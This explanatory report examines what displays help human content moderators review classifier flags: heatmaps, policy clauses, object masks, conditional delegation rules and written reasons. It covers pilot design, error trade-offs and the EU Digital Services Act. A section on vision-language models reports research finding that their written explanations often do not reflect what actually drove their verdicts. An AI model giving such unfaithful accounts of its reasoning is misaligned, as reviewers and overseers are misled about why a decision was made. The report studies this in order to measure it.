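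Even if accuracy stays the same, speed can be a good reason to show highlights. At the Snapchat moderators' pace, reviewing the hypothetical platform's 28,800 flagged posts would take about 145 hours, and the tags would save nearly 11 of those hours. Harmless posts would also return sooner if the platform hides them while they await review. But speed justifies highlights only if errors do not shift towards missed violations, which happened when Carton and colleagues showed highlights alone.

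In these experiments, no explanation both saved time and improved accuracy. Tags made the Snapchat moderators faster but not more accurate. Intent tags improved accuracy in Carvallo and colleagues' study but added about 6 seconds per post. The expert explanations in *BIASX* also improved accuracy but added about 4 seconds to a typical decision of 10.6 seconds. The extra time may partly explain the improvement, since people who stop to consider an explanation are less likely to judge a post by a single offensive word.

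## Choosing what to show reviewers and measuring the effect

The experiments so far give a moderation team little reason to add heatmaps to its ordinary review queue. But none tested working moderators on images, so a team that expects a benefit would have to run its own trial. It would first have to choose who sees the heatmaps, whether they appear before or after the reviewer makes a judgement, and whether the classifier's score appears beside them.

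### Who sees the maps

Developers need the maps for debugging, and policy specialists can use them to look for patterns in batches of errors.

Maps still help reviewers of single posts most when the object is small and the picture is crowded, so a team could turn them on for only a few rules, such as a ban on extremist symbols.

Reviewers who handle appeals should probably not see Grad-CAM or attention maps. The user has asked for a fresh decision, and a map would draw the reviewer's attention to whatever raised the classifier's score the first time.

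Reviewers can ignore a "show map" button, but making maps optional may not stop misleading ones from affecting decisions. Calabrese and colleagues surveyed Snapchat moderators, and 80% said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt. If reviewers used the button in the same way, they would open maps mainly for the hardest posts, where a misleading map is most likely to change the decision.

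### Before or after the first judgement

A map can save time only if it appears with the post. If it appears after the reviewer's first decision, it can't influence that decision, and the team can record how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the map. But reviewers must then decide twice on every post. If the second decision takes five seconds, the 28,800 flagged posts on the hypothetical platform would take 40 more hours.

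People can still over-rely on an AI when they make their own decision before seeing its answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, first alone and then with a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

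The researchers then had the AI give arguments for its answer when the person's trust was low and against it when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but they did not stop people from rejecting good advice.

A moderation team could easily copy the pause. The closest equivalent to a counter-argument would be to show a map of the evidence for "harmless" next to the standard map, but these experiments did not test that. Adapting the display to trust would be harder, because people had to report their trust after every case and the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone. Moderators also rarely learn the right answer, so their trust may have little to do with the classifier's accuracy.

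### With or without the score

A map alone doesn't show how strong the evidence was. The score would show this if it were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 broke a rule. But every post in the queue has already passed the threshold, so reviewers would see mostly high scores even if most of the flags were wrong, as on the hypothetical platform.

The team can use the score to order the queue without showing reviewers the score. If reviewers want a number, the share of similar past flags that proved correct would be easier to interpret than the score. A trial of the map and score together should also test each one alone, or the team won't know which one changed the decisions.

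### A pilot with 1,000 flagged posts

Suppose a team selects 1,000 flagged posts, of which 700 are harmless and 300 break a rule. Two reviewers judge each post, and only one of them sees a map.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 140 (20%) | 105 (15%) |
| Violating posts missed | 45 (15%) | 66 (22%) |
| All errors | 185 | 171 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 82.9% |

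With the maps, wrong removals fall by 35, but missed violations rise by almost half, from 45 to 66. A team that measured only accuracy would overlook this increase and adopt the maps.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed violation is r times as harmful as a wrong removal, the total harm is 140 + 45r without maps and 105 + 66r with them. The maps reduce the total harm only if r is below 35/21, or about 1.7. That may be true for spam, but hardly for threats of violence. The team should set r for each rule before the trial, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

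The maps may not have improved the reviewers' judgement at all. Reviewers removed fewer posts of both kinds, as they might have done if a manager had told them to be more lenient. Signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise, separates leniency from the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Its usual measure is:

d′ = z(share of violations removed) − z(share of harmless posts removed)

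The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the pilot, d′ is 1.88 without maps and 1.81 with them, so reviewers were slightly worse at telling violations from harmless posts when they had maps. If the theory's assumptions hold, reviewers without maps who were lenient enough to remove only 105 harmless posts would miss about 60 violations instead of 66, so new instructions would work better than the maps.

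### Random assignment, test items and sample size

The team should assign the maps at random. If reviewers chose when to use them, the posts with maps would probably be harder than the rest, and the comparison would be unfair.

Reviewers also differ too much in accuracy and speed for a simple comparison of two small groups. Without explanations, the accuracy of Calabrese and colleagues' moderators ranged from 73% to 92%, and their average time per post from 6.6 to 45 seconds. Each moderator therefore worked in all three conditions, in random order. The researchers rotated three blocks of 800 posts so that every block appeared equally often in each condition. They discarded the first 20 posts in each condition because moderators were still getting used to the display. A team can copy this design, though habits learned with maps may carry over into the blocks without them.

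Measuring reviewers' errors requires posts whose correct decisions are known. In normal work, the reviewer's decision is usually final. Appeals reveal some wrong removals, but a missed violation may never be discovered. Several policy experts can agree on the correct decisions for a set of test posts without seeing a map or score, and the team can then mix those posts into the queue unmarked. Calabrese and colleagues had to compare professional moderators' decisions with crowdworkers' labels, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels.

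Some test posts should have a map from a different post. If reviewers do as well with these maps as with the real ones, any benefit from the real maps doesn't come from their content.

The usual formula for the number of decisions needed in each condition is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

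| Measure | Without maps | With maps | Needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20% | 15% | About 900 harmless posts |
| Missed violations | 15% | 22% | About 480 violating posts |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 82.9% | About 11,700 posts |

If 30% of test posts are violations, 1,600 test posts per condition would be enough to measure both error rates. The 1,000 posts in the pilot would give only a 69% chance of detecting the change in wrong removals and 60% for the change in misses. Detecting a change in accuracy would take a much larger sample because the two changes partly cancel out. If one post in 20 is a test post, collecting the 3,200 test decisions requires 64,000 reviews.

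The formula assumes that decisions are independent. If each reviewer works in only one condition and judges 30 violating posts, a correlation of 0.05 among each reviewer's errors multiplies the required number of violating posts by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. The team would then need about 1,180 per condition instead of 480.

### Policy clauses, object masks and rules for trusting the model

Other displays may be more useful to a reviewer than a map. The table compares their cost, whether a reviewer can check them, and the evidence for them.

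| Display | Cost | Can a reviewer check it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or word map | Low | Hardly, since it describes the score | No reliable gain in judging posts |
| Policy clause | Very low if the classifier has one output per rule | Yes, against the post | No effect on moderators' speed or accuracy |
| Object mask | High, with many model runs per image | Yes, the object is visible | Tested against hand-drawn outlines, not with reviewers |
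| Rules for when to trust the model | Staff time in advance, little per post | Yes, on past decisions | More precise than the model alone, on text |
| Written reason | One run of a large model | Claims about the post, but not about the model | Mixed results with people, weak match to the model |

The policy clause is the best default because it is very easy to display and identifies the rule the reviewer needs to check. It did not make the Snapchat moderators faster, with an estimated effect of 0.02 seconds per post. It can also mislead reviewers if the classifier picks the wrong rule, so they need an easy way to choose another.

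Object masks are easier to check than blurred heatmaps because they have a definite outline. Hang and colleagues' masks marked most of the harmful objects in their test images. However, a neat outline around a toy gun might make a false positive look more convincing.

Rules for when to trust the model reduce the number of posts that people have to review. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people write these rules before the model is deployed. Under a typical rule, the system acts on the model's prediction if a comment contains a certain word and the model classifies it as toxic. Comments outside the rules go to manual review or another model.

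The researchers asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten such rules each. One group saw only the model's predictions, a second also saw highlighted words, and a third saw both of these and a list of the words the model used most often. A fourth group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment containing a given word. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, and the researchers tested the rules on Wikipedia and on Reddit, where the model was much weaker.

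On both sites, combining the model with people's rules gave higher precision than the model alone, so a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. The combination beat ordinary keyword rules only on Wikipedia. Highlights did not lead to better rules on either site. On Reddit, the list of frequent words made the rules worse, apparently because it encouraged people to choose a swear word that is also common in harmless comments.

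These results are relevant to false positives because the rules limit automatic action to cases where the model is usually right. Moderators of one Reddit community asked Lai and colleagues to shut down a version of their model running there because it reported too many harmless comments. A marketplace could use a similar rule to let its classifier act alone on weapon flags except in the toy category. Such a rule for images would need its own test, and the team should check every rule on past decisions, including any rule suggested by a heatmap.

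### Written reasons from vision-language models

A vision-language model can generate a one-sentence explanation of why a post might break a rule. A reviewer can check the explanation against the post and the policy, but it may not describe what produced the model's verdict.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treated each explanation as a hypothesis to test. Their software extracts the visual concepts it mentions, edits them in the image, and checks whether the model's answer and explanation change accordingly. On 120 questions about images, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and what affected the answers.

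*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, using about 5,300 pairs of photographs that differ by one object. The researchers asked eight open models the same question about both photographs in each pair and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when removing it changes the probabilities more. The table gives the average correlation between the size of that change and how often the explanations mention the object, where 0 means no relationship.

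| | Questions about a photograph | Whether a statement fits a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

Even the highest figure for a single model, 0.324, means that mentions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the object's effect. Part of the weakness comes from the measurement, since a manual check of 141 examples found problems with the edit or its description in 12% and errors in detecting mentions in 8%. Explanations written after the answer still did better than those written before it for all eight models on both tasks. A moderation team can therefore take the score from a "Yes" or "No" answer and ask for the reason afterwards.

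Training can improve the written explanations a model gives for its verdicts on memes. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier systems that explained before giving a verdict were less accurate than those that gave only a verdict, partly because their explanations often missed the relevant rule or target. They trained a model on a policy manual, then on specific types of attack and target, and finally on the hateful-or-not decision as well. The resulting model was more accurate than the verdict-only systems.

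The explanations were judged by their similarity to human-written ones and by how certain the model was of its verdict after writing them. Similarity measures plausibility. Certainty shows that an explanation leads to a clear verdict, but an explanation that misdescribes the picture could do that too.

In *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Detecting Harmful Content in Code-Switched Children's Media*, Guillermo, Catapang and Oco (2026) propose combining maps with written explanations. A language model would generate the explanations for moderators from a classifier's attention weights and heatmaps. The researchers plan to measure the explanations' faithfulness automatically and leave a study with moderators for later. A fluent explanation could hide the map's faults. For example, a reviewer might doubt a diffuse heatmap but accept a written claim that the model reacted to a weapon.

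A written reason can help reviewers judge a post even if it does not reflect how the model reached its decision, as long as it is true of the post and cites the right rule. The display should therefore present it as a claim to check, not as the reason for the flag. The trial should include false positives with persuasive but wrong reasons, because GPT-3.5's mistaken explanations misled people in the *BIASX* experiment.

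### What EU law requires

Two articles of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) matter most here, and both have applied to content moderation since February 2024. Under Article 17, hosting services, including social networks and marketplaces, must normally give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons if they restrict the user's post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term in question, any use of automated tools and how to appeal.

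Article 20 requires online platforms, except most micro and small companies, to offer a free internal complaint system. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions by automated means alone. The article does not require a person to review every post before the platform removes it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance and override it. The article does not normally apply to moderation classifiers, because ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for the listed uses, it does not take effect until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the date partly because the technical standards were delayed, according to the European Parliament's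 *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

None of these articles requires heatmaps, and a heatmap alone would not satisfy Article 17 because it does not identify the rule that was applied. The reviewer's reason, the policy clause and a note that an automated system flagged the post would come much closer to satisfying it.
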